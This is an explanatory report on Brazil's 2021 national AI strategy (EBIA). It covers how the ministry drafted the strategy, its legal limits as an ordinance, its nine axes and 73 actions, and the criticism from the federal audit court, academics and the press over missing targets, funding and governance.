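# Brazil's 2021 national AI strategy (EBIA) and the criticism of it

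## How the strategy was written, 2018 to 2021

The Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA) is Brazil's national strategy for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) issued it in April 2021 and replaced it with an amended version that July. It has six objectives, and its 73 "strategic actions" are grouped under nine thematic axes. Its subjects range from research and schooling to policing.

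In *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante*, Nunes (2021) reported that technology and business circles welcomed EBIA because the government had finally made it official, three years late. Magrani (2021), in *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial*, also thought it late and objected that it did not cover every aspect of AI governance. The federal audit court (Tribunal de Contas da União, TCU), a non-judicial body that checks federal spending and programmes for Congress, made more serious criticisms. In a survey that began in February 2021, its auditors concluded that EBIA's objectives were not specific or measurable, had no dates attached, and amounted in practice to guidelines. Since then, the dispute has largely been about whether Brazil had a plan in 2021 or only a statement of good intentions.

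In a national AI strategy, a government states what it wants from the technology and what it proposes to do. The TCU's auditors found that other countries' strategies cover much the same subjects: productivity, jobs, education, research, ethics, and the use of AI to make public services cheaper. The strategies differ more in how far they commit anyone to act. China's sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, while the auditors judged that the United States had no real plan to coordinate its activities.

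The MCTI's remit clearly covered the research side of such a strategy, but less clearly the rest. On 7 April 2021, the day after signing EBIA's ordinance, the minister, Marcos Pontes, set out the ministry's responsibilities in a slide presentation, *Uma Ferramenta para o Desenvolvimento Sustentável do Brasil* (Pontes, 2021). He listed science and innovation policy, computing and automation, space, nuclear policy, biosafety, trade in sensitive goods, and coordination with states and municipalities. Other ministries are responsible for schools, employment and the police.

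### What a ministerial ordinance can do

That division of labour matters because EBIA's legal form is the ordinance (*portaria*), an administrative act that a minister signs. Both EBIA ordinances rank below laws, which Congress passes, and decrees, which the president signs. The July ordinance is based on article 87 of the Constitution, which lets ministers issue instructions for carrying out laws and decrees and perform acts within the powers that the president gives them.

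A minister cannot create a budget by ordinance. Article 167 of the Constitution forbids the government to start a programme that is not in the annual budget law, which Congress must approve. The MCTI could spend money it already had on EBIA's actions, but the ordinance gave it no new money. A minister also cannot use an ordinance to give orders to another minister. Article 2 of the April ordinance, which the TCU quotes, gives tasks only to the MCTI, "within the scope of its responsibilities". The first task is to set up the bodies and practices needed to prioritise, carry out, monitor and update the strategic actions. If an action involved schools or police forces, the MCTI could propose it, persuade the ministry concerned and perhaps help pay for it, but it could not compel anyone to act.

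The auditors contrasted EBIA with two federal policies that had a stronger legal basis. Congress passed the National Education Plan as a law in 2014, with measurable goals and deadlines. A presidential decree established the Digital Government Strategy for 2020 to 2022, and one of the strategy's initiatives required AI features in at least 12 federal public services by 2022. EBIA was only an ordinance, so it could not bind the Ministry of Education or guarantee funds. But a minister can write numbers and dates into an ordinance for the ministry's own work, so the legal form does not explain why the MCTI set itself so few targets.

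In its December 2025 evaluation, Brazil's Senate fairly described the strategy as a guiding document that the ministry had formalised by ordinance.

### From E-Digital to a separate strategy

EBIA grew out of a broader policy, the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation (E-Digital), which the government approved in March 2018. E-Digital contained 100 actions for digitising the economy. According to EBIA (MCTI, 2021), E-Digital had already indicated that AI deserved priority because it would affect the whole country.

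E-Digital, EBIA's parent strategy, has a stronger legal basis than EBIA because it rests on a presidential decree as well as an ordinance. Its preparation also involved more of the government. In a presentation of the timetable, the ministry, then called the MCTIC because it also handled communications, described a working group of several ministries that met weekly, a first consultation of 130 specialists, talks with industry, academics and civil society, and then a consultation open to everyone (MCTIC, 2017). The last step was to send the text to the Casa Civil, the president's coordinating office, as a draft decree. In describing how it drafted EBIA, the MCTI mentions consulting public bodies but no interministerial group, and the process ended with the science minister.

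Work on AI was under way by early 2019. Gontijo (2019), a set of slides by the MCTIC's director for digital innovation, covered AI initiatives around the world and the ministry's thinking as of April that year. In May the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, adopted its AI Principles, and Brazil endorsed them without being a member. The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They are recommendations and carry no penalties. The TCU treats all five as EBIA's foundation, and the MCTI says it drew up the nine axes in light of them. However, the passage of EBIA that introduces the principles lists only the first four, omitting accountability, which concerns who is responsible for an AI system's results.

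Ordinance 1.122, of 19 March 2020, then made AI a priority for research, technology and innovation projects from 2020 to 2023. The ministry had already hired its consultants in 2019, and the public consultation had closed a fortnight before the minister signed the ordinance. The ordinance gave official standing to work already in progress, although EBIA's introduction presents the strategy as following from it. The July 2021 ordinance cites Ordinance 1.122 as part of its legal basis.

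### Consultants, comparisons and a public consultation

The MCTI describes the drafting as three steps, which partly overlapped. In 2019 it hired AI consultants through a technical cooperation project with UNESCO. Their main task was to study the likely social and economic effects of AI and examine policies that would limit the harm and increase the benefit. At this stage academics and researchers also answered a questionnaire about their familiarity with AI and their views on policy questions such as attracting companies that do research in Brazil, international partnerships, ethical principles, and AI in health and public security. The ministry's account of its method does not include the number of respondents or their answers.

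It is even briefer on the second step, the comparison with existing policies in Brazil and abroad. Some of the results appear in EBIA's introduction, which lists what other governments were doing: opening public data, supporting start-ups, funding frontier research, and setting up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. The TCU's auditors had the consultants' study, which contained figures on the problems EBIA was meant to address. But because the drafters had not used an explicit method for identifying those problems, the auditors could not tell whether these were the right figures or whether there were enough of them. They added that the public would find it hard to check the material the ministry had based the strategy on.

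The public consultation is much better documented. It ran from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020 on Participa.br, a federal government website. According to *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2020), the submission from ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, the consultation's purpose at this first stage was to raise and answer questions about the changes AI brings. Each subject had its own page, with a short text on uses and dilemmas followed by points for discussion, most of them questions. Contributors therefore commented on themes rather than on the 73 actions the ministry eventually adopted. The MCTI's account records no second public round on a finished draft.

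The headings were close to the axes of the final strategy and included legislation and ethics, skills, the workforce, research and entrepreneurship, AI in industry, AI in government, and public security. Idec's *Síntese da Contribuição para Consulta Pública*, a summary of the consumer association's submission, also lists a heading for "priorities and objectives". That heading did not become an axis, although EBIA has a short section of objectives.

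The MCTI puts the number of contributions to the public consultation at about 1,000, and the TCU puts it at more than 1,000. *Análise da Consulta Pública sobre Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, by Antunes and Vicentin of the University of Campinas, gives the most careful count, 908, based partly on a tabulation by ITS Rio. The MCTI's figure is a fair rounding of that count, but the TCU's looks slightly too high.

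Legislation, regulation and ethical use drew 28 per cent of the 908 submissions to the public consultation, more than any other topic. Individuals who named no organisation or sector sent 39.87 per cent of the total. Companies, universities and non-profit organisations sent nearly all the rest in fairly equal shares, and government bodies sent two. Microsoft's *Consulta Pública referente à Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* is one of the corporate submissions.

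The open record therefore contains almost nothing from the other parts of government whose cooperation the MCTI would later need but could not command. This does not prove that they had no say, since officials can reach a ministry without using a public website, and the MCTI lists public bodies among those it consulted.

EBIA states only that the contributions served as a basis for the strategy, and the MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a progress report, repeats the sentence almost word for word. Neither account of the drafting explains which proposals the ministry accepted or rejected, or why.

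Antunes and Vicentin tested the claim for one heading, public security, by comparing the contributions with the final text. The contributors cited 67 different sources, and more than two thirds of the references were to technical standards and recommendations or to scientific literature. The researchers found that several of the contributors' central concerns appear only superficially in EBIA, including a data protection law for criminal matters, people's control over information about themselves, and more diverse teams to build the systems that police use. The contributors also wanted a clearer position on whether the police should use facial recognition at all. This is good evidence that the ministry made only superficial use of the contributions on public security, a contentious area. It doesn't show how the ministry treated contributions under the other headings, for which nobody seems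 to have made the same comparison.

### The ministry loses drafting staff

The ministry split between the end of the consultation and the publication of EBIA. In June 2020 President Bolsonaro re-created a separate Ministry of Communications by Provisional Measure 980, and the MCTIC became the MCTI. A provisional measure is a presidential act that takes effect at once and then needs Congress's approval. According to a later MCTI presentation, this one removed telecommunications, broadcasting and postal services from the science ministry's duties.

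According to the TCU, several of the officials responsible for drafting EBIA moved to the new ministry. The auditors list this among the limitations of their survey because it made information about the strategy hard to obtain. Idec's submission describes the consultation as an initiative of the MCTIC's Telecommunications Secretariat. This may explain why the split affected the drafting team, since the ministry lost telecommunications. The edition of EBIA that the ministry published in July 2021 bears the name of another office, the Secretariat for Entrepreneurship and Innovation.

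The loss of staff who understood the consultation may partly explain why EBIA came out vague, because they left before the ministry had turned hundreds of comments into a policy. The TCU did not draw that conclusion, however. For each of its five findings against EBIA, the auditors recorded the causes as "not identified".

### The April and July texts

Pontes signed Ordinance 4.617 on 6 April 2021. The official gazette published it on 12 April, the date given in *Brazil*, a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance. The short ordinance creates EBIA and its axes, states its purposes and assigns duties to the MCTI. The text that people read and debate as the strategy is an annex to the ordinance.

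On 13 July Pontes signed Ordinance 4.979, which replaced the annex to the April ordinance but left its articles unchanged. It contains no reason for the change and does not mark the amendments. This makes the debate harder to follow, because the first critics, including Nunes, were writing about the April text, while the TCU assessed the July one.

The main lines stayed the same. Gontijo's presentation *Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial*, dated 8 July 2021, five days before the replacement, gave the general aim and the six objectives in almost the same words as the July annex. The number of actions probably did not change either. The MCTI's undated slides, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, include figures from April 2021, refer only to the first ordinance and show 73 actions, the same total that the TCU counted in the July text.

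One identifiable change between the April and July versions is stylistic. Both call for constant monitoring and adjustment of the strategy because the pace of AI's development tends to accelerate. The April text, as the TCU quotes it, introduces this reason with "because" (*pois*), and the July text uses "in view of the fact that" (*tendo em vista que*). The ministry kept revising the wording after that. In the gazette, the objectives may later unfold into "more specific actions", but the MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), the illustrated edition of the same month, omits the word "more".

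So the early complaints about EBIA's objectives and legal force apply equally to the version now in the ordinance. Criticism that quotes the wording of a single action needs more caution, because the ministry may have changed that wording in July without saying so.

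## What the strategy says and who was to carry it out

The July 2021 text begins with a general aim: to develop and use AI so as to advance science and solve concrete Brazilian problems, starting where the benefits are likely to be greatest. Under that aim the MCTI sets six objectives:

1. help to draw up ethical principles for responsible AI;
2. promote sustained investment in AI research and development;
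3. remove barriers to innovation in AI;
4. train professionals for the AI sector;
5. stimulate innovation and the development of Brazilian AI in an international setting;
6. promote cooperation between public and private bodies, industry and research centres.

EBIA's six objectives lack numbers and dates, but the Senate's evaluation, *Plano de Trabalho* (Senado Federal, 2025), still lists them as the strategy's objectives.

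The strategy then assesses Brazil's position, reporting that the country spent 1.27 per cent of its GDP on research and development, against an OECD average of 2.39 per cent, and ranked 66th in a global innovation index. Some of the figures look unreliable. The strategy states that AI start-ups in 2019 attracted US$224 million in the United States, US$45 million in China and US$1 million in Brazil, but a few paragraphs later it puts worldwide funding for such companies at more than US$20 billion in 2018. If these figures measure the same thing, they are unlikely to both be right. The ministry does not say which figures in the assessment it hoped to change, or by how much.

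### Nine axes and 73 actions

Each axis has a discussion, often several pages long, and a list of strategic actions. The three cross-cutting axes apply to every use of AI, and the six vertical axes each cover one field.

| Axis | Type | Actions | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | Cross-cutting | 12 | Stimulate ethical AI by funding research; map legal barriers to AI development |
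| AI governance | Cross-cutting | 15 | Stimulate organisations to create AI ethics committees; create a Brazilian AI observatory |
| International aspects | Cross-cutting | 4 | Promote exchanges of AI researchers; foster exports of Brazilian AI systems |
| Education ("qualifications for a digital future") | Vertical | 9 | Develop a digital literacy programme for all levels of schooling; set up technology training for teachers |
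| Workforce and training | Vertical | 6 | Stimulate employers to train staff continuously; stimulate specialists to stay in Brazil |
| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | Vertical | 7 | Define priority areas for investment; promote a research environment free of bias |
| Use in productive sectors | Vertical | 4 | Foster start-ups through public-private partnerships; add incentives for small firms to existing programmes |
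| Use in public administration | Vertical | 10 | Put AI into at least 12 federal services by 2022; set ethical values for federal use of AI |
| Public security | Vertical | 6 | Set up oversight of AI in public security; draft a data protection law for the field |
| **Total** | | **73** | |

The axes on legislation and governance together contain 27 actions, more than a third of the total. The axis on research, the MCTI's own field, has seven. This suggests that much of the strategy concerned conduct and rules rather than research, though the number of actions doesn't measure their cost or importance.

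Of the 73 actions, 25 begin with verbs of encouragement: 13 with "stimulate" (*estimular*), eight with "promote", two with "encourage" and two with "foster". These actions are hard to fail at, since one seminar or partnership might count as stimulation. Another 20 begin with "create", "establish", "develop" or "draw up", and some of these have a definite product, such as an AI observatory, so it is possible to check whether they were carried out.

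The strategy is vague partly because of its verbs and partly because it leaves out specifics. For example, one action would make compatibility with ethical AI a technical requirement in public tenders. The ministry's example is that facial recognition systems would have to keep their rate of false positives (wrong matches between a face and a person on file) below "a certain threshold", but it does not suggest what the threshold should be.

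Some of the strategy's discussion is also firmer than the actions it lists. The education axis warns against using AI to monitor children and adolescents, but the corresponding action is to "evaluate" ways of bringing AI into schools with their rights in mind. The legislation axis points to the need for a copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works), but none of its 12 actions mentions copyright.

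### One target, and the measurements left for later

EBIA's only action with both a number and a date is the commitment to put AI into at least 12 federal public services by 2022. This target came from the Digital Government Strategy and would have applied even if the MCTI had never published EBIA.

At the end of 2022, anyone with a list of federal services could check whether the action had met its target of at least 12 using AI. The TCU treats an explicit quantity and a deadline as the minimum for a clear target, and this action has both. But it is still a weak test, because the action does not define an AI feature or give the number of services that already had one. A government could also reach 12 by adding chatbots that don't help users.

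The last of the 15 governance actions is to define general indicators and specific ones for sectors such as farming, finance and health. The MCTI set no deadline for this action, and it put off deciding how to measure whether the strategy was working until after the strategy had begun. It therefore also risked losing the starting values against which to measure any change.

That work was still under way in December 2023. The MCTI's *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023), the minutes of a meeting that month, records a presentation by Caroline Pereira of the Centre for Management and Strategic Studies (CGEE), which supported the ministry. She was comparing other countries' AI indicators with EBIA to see which ones fitted. The ministry had not followed its own advice in the axis on productive sectors, which was that investment programmes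 should set specific objectives and indicators of success, including cost, accuracy and the effect on fundamental rights.

In its research axis, the strategy suggests that Brazil may need a priority programme for AI, with incentives to direct more money to it from the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT), a main source of public research funding. The fund could pay for anything from training to investment in start-ups. The related action is to expand research by making specific resources available for AI. Neither passage specifies an amount, a share of the fund or a year.

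In its slides on EBIA, the MCTI gave a cost of R$160 million over up to ten years for its planned applied research centres, with companies paying half. But such figures belonged to separate programmes, and the ministry did not include them in the strategy's actions.

### Study first, and regulate by risk

EBIA's position on regulation starts from the observations that Brazil was adopting AI gradually and that its general data protection law (LGPD), which had recently come into force, already covered several of the problems. Under the LGPD, people can ask for a review of decisions about them based only on automated processing of their personal data. Companies must explain their criteria on request, though they may protect trade secrets. If a company refuses, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

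The MCTI concludes from this that Brazil should study AI's effects in different sectors and avoid regulation that might "unnecessarily" limit innovation, adoption or development. It also warns that rules for a fast-changing technology soon become obsolete, and that rules written for one particular technology may duplicate existing law.

The ministry does not rule out regulation. It proposes that any new rules build on existing law, focus on principles and outcomes, weigh risks and benefits with the individual at the centre, and assess effects in context. Where regulation is "inevitable", it says, the government should give those affected enough time to contribute.

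The governance axis is more protective. In it, the ministry invokes the precautionary principle and calls for an analysis to identify high-risk uses, such as life-critical operations in health care or the monitoring of public spaces. It says that intervention should be proportionate to the risk and that any restrictions should apply only to specific uses. The legislation axis illustrates the difference in risk with two mistakes by facial recognition systems. If a system at a border misidentifies a traveller, the mistake can interfere with that person's freedom of movement, so a human must be able to intervene. If a screen in a shop mistakes a young professional for a pensioner and shows the wrong advertisement, nobody needs to intervene immediately, and perhaps not at all.

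These positions are compatible, because a country can do without a general AI law for the time being and still put strict controls on a few dangerous uses. But EBIA doesn't explain how to identify those uses. It gives examples of high risk but provides neither a full classification nor a body to make one. Most of the relevant actions are voluntary or exploratory: consensual standards, codes of conduct, ethics committees and regulatory sandboxes. One of the stronger actions is to create criteria for human intervention where an automated decision carries a high risk of harm. The word "unnecessarily" settles very little, because people disagree about which limits are necessary.

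Congress was considering AI bills before the studies were finished. The MCTI progress report mentions two of them, 21/2020 and 872/2021, among the policies that EBIA's group on legislation had to take into account.

### Facial recognition and the police

The public security axis contains the strategy's most concrete evidence of possible harm. Brazilian police were already using facial recognition, which led to 10 per cent of arrests in one Rio de Janeiro battalion's area between July and October 2019. The MCTI also cites tests by NIST, the US standards institute, that found many more false positives for people with African or Asian features than for white Europeans, and more for women than for men.

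Its Brazilian evidence on race comes from the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC), which counted 151 people whom police in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba arrested with the help of facial recognition between March and October 2019. CESeC had information on race for 42 of them, and 38 of those (90.5 per cent) were Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics combines *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown).

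That proportion is striking, but it covers little more than a quarter of the arrests. EBIA does not compare it with arrests made without the technology or report how many of the 151 arrests were mistakes. The figure alone does not show whether the cause was inaccurate software, the choice of faces to search for or where police put cameras. All three would concern a policymaker, but each would need a different remedy.

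The ministry's answer is supervision. The six actions are to:

- set up mechanisms to oversee the use of AI in public security;
- stimulate agencies to produce a data protection impact report before they introduce AI monitoring;
- give people under surveillance effective ways to respond;
- publish statistics and results;
- draft a data protection law for public security;
- create a regulatory sandbox for privacy and data protection in police AI.

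The proposed law would fill a gap, because the LGPD applies only in a limited way to data the state processes for public security. A committee of jurists appointed by the Chamber of Deputies was already working on a draft. In the sandbox, organisations that met minimum safety conditions would face no penalties for risks found during testing. After testing, the regulator would decide whether the product could go on the market.

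A sandbox could therefore keep a particular product out of use, but it suits new systems better than those that police in four states were already using to make arrests. The oversight mechanisms matter more for those police systems. In its discussion, the ministry describes good oversight as having an independent authority, prior authorisation of surveillance, continuous monitoring and legal remedies for abuse. The action itself includes only "supervisory mechanisms", without specifying who would provide them.

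EBIA proposes neither a ban nor a moratorium on police facial recognition. The ministry had no power to impose either on police forces, but it could have recommended a moratorium, just as it recommended impact reports that it had no power to impose. Recommending one would have given the clearer position that contributors to the consultation had asked for, though supervised use might preserve whatever help the technology gives in finding fugitives.

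### The committee and its working groups

The ordinance left the MCTI to create EBIA's governing bodies, and the annex assigns no action to a named agency. The TCU reports that when its auditors asked about this, the ministry replied that internal rules would establish the governance structure.

A governance committee first met on 7 May 2021, a month after Pontes signed the ordinance. At its second meeting, on 1 July, it approved nine thematic subcommittees, one for each axis. It adopted its internal rules on 30 September and met for the fourth time on 7 December. According to the MCTI, the committee consisted of the ministry, an AI innovation network that the ministry ran with Embrapii (which co-finances industrial research), and invited institutions.

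The OECD's *Governance Committee of the Brazilian AI Strategy*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists the committee's functions. The committee was to monitor and evaluate EBIA, work with other public bodies to keep their programmes consistent with it, share information, and liaise with states, municipalities and foreign counterparts. It could propose measures and legal acts to the authorities with the power to adopt them, and it could decide whether to set up a technical forum with scientists, business and civil society. These functions did not allow it to spend money or give orders, and the OECD entry lists its estimated budget as "not applicable".

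The MCTI says it grouped certain actions by subject and made an invited institution responsible for carrying them out. No ministry led any of the nine subcommittees. Brasscom, an association of technology companies, coordinated the one on education, with the Brazilian Computer Society as its alternate. Two other industry associations, ABES and Assespro, led those on legislation and international aspects. The anti-corruption organisation Transparência Brasil coordinated the one on public security, with the Ministry of Justice as its alternate.

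The invited institutions had expertise and contacts that a short-staffed ministry could use, and a trade association may be well placed to persuade its members to adopt a code of conduct. But it cannot change the school curriculum or supervise the police. For those actions, the coordinators would have to persuade the responsible authority, just as the MCTI would have to if it acted itself.

Government did take part in the subcommittee on legislation, which listed 35 participants besides its two coordinators. They included the foreign and economy ministries, universities, Transparência Brasil, and companies such as Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Facebook. The subcommittee met twice in 2021, in August and September, and chose to begin with a set of recommendations on ethical AI and reducing bias.

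The full committee met four times in eight months of 2021, then took two more years to hold its next four meetings. The MCTI minutes of the eighth meeting, on 5 December 2023, list 54 people, including staff from research funders, the data protection authority, industry groups and digital rights organisations. Nobody is listed as representing the education, health or justice ministries, although the details of online participants are incomplete, according to the minutes. Eliana Emediato, the MCTI official who closed the meeting, said the success of the committee's decisions depended on the active participation of all its members.

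## The criticism, 2021 to 2023

Soon after EBIA came out, Gaspar and Mendonça, two researchers at the FGV Law School's Center for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy* that it looked more like a letter of intent than a practical plan. They complained that the ministry had not named anyone to run the strategy, chosen indicators of success or set a timetable for reviews, whereas E-Digital, the parent strategy, had measurable benchmarks for each of its nine axes. They cited only the April ordinance, but the TCU later found much the same gaps in the July text.

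They also argued that some of the strategic actions were really objectives. One action is to encourage transparency about AI systems and promote respect for human rights and diversity, which they thought belonged in the introduction to a set of principles. Another is to encourage specialists to stay in Brazil, with no indication of how. During the consultation, Brasscom had pointed the ministry to Singapore's AI framework, which derives good practices from principles, and the association Data Privacy Brasil had pointed it to the 2018 Toronto Declaration. Gaspar and Mendonça considered both documents more detailed than EBIA.

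Magrani is right that the strategy was late. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and Argentina and Colombia had theirs by 2019. But the delay gave the ministry a chance to learn from other countries, and how little it used that chance matters more than the delay itself.

### How the audit court assessed EBIA

The TCU's full court adopted its ruling, Acórdão 1139/2022, on 25 May 2022. Its auditors had sent an electronic questionnaire to 293 federal organisations, and 263 replied in time. The questionnaire covered how each organisation used AI rather than EBIA itself, though people sometimes cite the results alongside the criticism of the strategy. The auditors assessed EBIA by reading the July text and the consultants' study and asking the MCTI to complete a self-assessment.

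According to the TCU, 100 of the 263 organisations that answered the questionnaire (38 per cent) had no intention of using AI, while 75 had at least begun pilot projects. Organisations using or considering AI and those with no interest in it both cited a shortage of staff who understood the technology as their most common obstacle. Only 32 of the 163 that were at least discussing AI had a plan to train people. EBIA had no baseline figures, and the auditors meant these to serve as a baseline for later surveys.

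The auditors assessed EBIA using the court's standard framework for judging public policies, which covers diagnosis of the problem, choice between alternatives, design, governance, budget, operation and evaluation. They applied only the first four parts because the MCTI published the strategy while the survey was under way. They therefore made no finding on whether EBIA had enough money, although critics often treat the lack of money and the lack of targets as a single criticism.

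The court made no recommendations to the ministry because its rules forbid them in this type of survey. It sent the report to the MCTI and to committees in both houses of Congress. It also converted the case into continuing oversight, with orders to evaluate how the government carried out EBIA and to indicate any measures needed to make it effective.

### No targets and no starting values

The auditors tested EBIA's six objectives against the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and judged that they met only the criterion of relevance. The auditors also could not tell which of the 73 actions served which objective, because the ministry had grouped the actions by axis and never linked them to the objectives.

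More damagingly, the auditors found that EBIA had no indicators, targets or baseline. They argued that without a baseline, nobody could later meaningfully assess what the policy had achieved. The ministry could have used two figures from its own text as indicators, Brazil's 66th place in a global innovation index and the 224 postgraduate programmes in digital technologies in 2016, but it never said that it meant to change either number.

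The auditors showed that EBIA's action to set up technology training for teachers could be turned into a target with little rewriting. In their version, the government would set up three distance-learning programmes, in statistics, data science and AI, for at least 2,000 teachers by 2023. This is a persuasive example of how to draft a target, but the science ministry could not have committed 2,000 teachers' time on its own authority.

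*Exame comparativo das estratégias nacionais de inteligência artificial* (Chiarini and Silveira, 2022), a discussion paper from the federal research institute Ipea, compared Brazil's strategy with those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and South Korea. South Korea had done what the auditors wanted by giving each of its nine objectives an indicator and targets for 2022 and 2030. For example, the government planned to raise the number of AI professionals trained each year from 300 in 2019 to 4,000 in 2022 and 8,000 in 2030.

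A numerical indicator can still be a poor one. South Korea measures its progress on AI ethics and preventing harm by its rank in a global cybersecurity index, which could rise even while companies kept using discriminatory algorithms. Brazil might have adopted equally poor indicators, but critics could then have argued about them and the government could have replaced them.

### Did the court call the strategy "unachievable"?

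The press published the harshest version of the court's verdict. *Brazil's national AI strategy is unachievable, government study finds* (2022), an article on Global Government Forum, a news site for civil servants, reported that the strategy's objectives were unachievable.

The headline has some basis in the ruling, which states that the objectives are not "specific, measurable, realistic (achievable)" or limited in time. In the SMART test, though, "achievable" means that a target is realistic in its context. EBIA's objectives had no target to measure against, so the auditors could not show that the objectives were realistic. The auditors did not argue that Brazil would be unable to promote investment in AI or train professionals.

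The auditors concluded that flaws in the drafting "may compromise" the strategy's implementation, monitoring and results. Aroldo Cedraz, the minister of the court who presented the case, omitted "may" from his opinion, and the article used his stronger wording. The article also states that most federal organisations do not plan to use AI, which contradicts the 38 per cent figure it gives a few paragraphs earlier.

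### A thin diagnosis

The auditors also objected that EBIA had no explicit logic model, an account of how its actions would produce results. A logic model sets out which resources fund which activities, what those activities produce, and how the products lead to changes outside the government. For instance, teacher training might lead to better lessons and eventually to more AI graduates. Setting out the steps lets a reader ask which one is likely to fail. The auditors treated the omission as a formal flaw, but one that made it hard to judge whether the proposed solutions suited the problems.

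Chiarini and Silveira examined the same weakness by asking how well each country had diagnosed the problems it wanted to solve. They rated each strategy on four questions.

| Question | Argentina | Brazil | Chile | Colombia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it rest on a study of the problem? | Consistent | Moderate | Moderate | Consistent | Moderate |
| Did it present the problem? | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
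| Did it show data and indicators over time? | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Consistent |
| Did it present a vision of the expected changes? | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

Brazil's ratings are the same as Chile's throughout, and Argentina has the same weak score for data. On this evidence, EBIA was typical of South American strategies, and South Korea's strategy was the exception.

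Some of the favourable ratings are generous. Brazil was rated "consistent" for presenting the problem largely because it arranged 73 actions under axes, but a list of actions does not identify the problems they are meant to address. The question about expected changes is about having a theory of how change will happen, but the paper gives full marks to any country with a general vision of the future. The TCU looked for the causal steps themselves and did not find them, so its stricter finding is more reliable on this point.

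The poor rating for data also reflected problems with EBIA's indicators. Chiarini and Silveira found that EBIA gave no earlier values for them, and could not see how the ministry had used them to choose its actions. One indicator was a global ranking of countries' ability to attract talent, in which Brazil came 96th for attraction and 115th for "external openness". According to EBIA, greater openness would improve the attraction score. But the openness score is based partly on the opinions of 118 executives in Brazil about matters such as foreign ownership and whether talented people move there. The ministry did not explain this and presented the score as a fact about the economy.

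Chiarini and Silveira also found that part of EBIA's introduction copies, without credit, a passage from a 2016 South Korean government plan, which claims that data and knowledge are taking precedence over labour and capital. The South Korean plan uses the passage as an epigraph, while EBIA uses it as a premise. Chiarini and Silveira criticised the copying and disputed the claim, arguing that capital remains as important as before because using data on a large scale requires huge physical infrastructure.

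One of their objections is overstated. They wrote that EBIA never returns to its objective of removing barriers to innovation, but one of its actions is to map legal barriers to AI development. Still, that action suggests that the ministry promised to remove barriers before it had identified them.

### Who was responsible, and with what money

Gaspar and Mendonça thought that EBIA's failure to name a governing body undermined the rest of the strategy, because what an action can achieve depends on who carries it out. They noted that the decrees behind two related policies, the National System for Digital Transformation and the National Internet of Things Plan, had created specific governance bodies. The TCU's auditors made the same criticism and added that EBIA had no formal system for monitoring and evaluation.

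In the month the auditors finished their work, the committee adopted the internal rules the ministry had promised, so EBIA had a governance structure by the time the court ruled. Cedraz did not include governance or monitoring among the three findings he highlighted, and he did not explain why.

The auditors' narrower point still holds. They cited a 2017 decree on public governance to argue that the policy's own legal text should set out much of the division of roles and decision-making, so that the public can see it and hold people to it. A committee's internal rules are easier to change and bind fewer people.

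MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento das Atividades* (2022) covers the period to December 2021, and the committee's secretariat compiled it from information it had received. The ministry therefore tracked activities under EBIA, but it could not compare results with targets because it had not set any.

The critics disagree about how long the strategy was meant to last. The auditors found no end date, while Chiarini and Silveira list its term as 2020 to 2022 and doubt that Brazil could solve such complex problems in two years. They do not explain these dates, which are odd for a strategy published in 2021. The dates match the term of the Digital Government Strategy, so Chiarini and Silveira may have confused the two strategies. The auditors' reading fits the text better, so the objection that the term was too short fails.

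The charge that EBIA had no money is based on its text and on comparison with other countries. Colombia's policy gives each agency an estimated annual sum, with a total of 121 billion Colombian pesos, about R$162 million at the March 2022 exchange rate. This shows that a government with a smaller economy could attach costs and responsible agencies to its actions. The total is not a fair measure of what Brazil should have spent, because it also covers digital projects with no direct link to AI. In the MCTI's defence, it was paying for AI research through other programmes, but EBIA was not directing that money if it would have been spent anyway.

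### Existing policies and absent ministries

Academic criticism in 2023 focused less on missing numbers and more on the policies Brazil already had. Since 1991 the government had given tax incentives to technology companies that did research, and laws from 2018 and 2019 extended these to AI. Brazil also had research funds, AI centres, an open data policy and a digital government programme. The critics argued that EBIA's main job was to make these policies work together, and that it failed because the ministry neither chose which ones to use nor involved the bodies that controlled them. Companies could keep collecting tax incentives without contributing anything to the strategy.

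This objection is more fundamental than the TCU's, because the ministry would have had no control over the tax incentives or the schools even if it had added a target to every action. It is also well supported, since EBIA assigned no action to a named agency.

The same critics blamed a populist government and a ministry unwilling to deal with society. This explanation is less convincing because the same government had included a number and a deadline in its Digital Government Strategy. The political climate therefore did not rule out concrete planning, though it may have made cooperation between ministries harder.

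Critics also argued that the drafters had shut out industry, universities and civil society, but all three had taken part in the consultation. The fair complaint is that the ministry never explained what it did with their contributions. For instance, ITS Rio and the Center for Technology and Society both raised the question of who should oversee AI, and contributors suggested creating new regulatory bodies or using existing ones. EBIA leaves the question open without giving a reason.

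The MCTI minutes of December 2023 show that outside groups had a larger role once the strategy was in force. Their presence on the governance committee does not make up for how the ministry drafted the text, but it weakens the claim that EBIA was closed to society. The absence of the ministries whose cooperation EBIA needed was more serious.

### Facial recognition

On racial bias, Gaspar and Mendonça acknowledged that EBIA warns of discrimination by facial recognition. But they objected that it still supports the use of these systems and leaves important safeguards to "regulatory bodies" that it does not identify.

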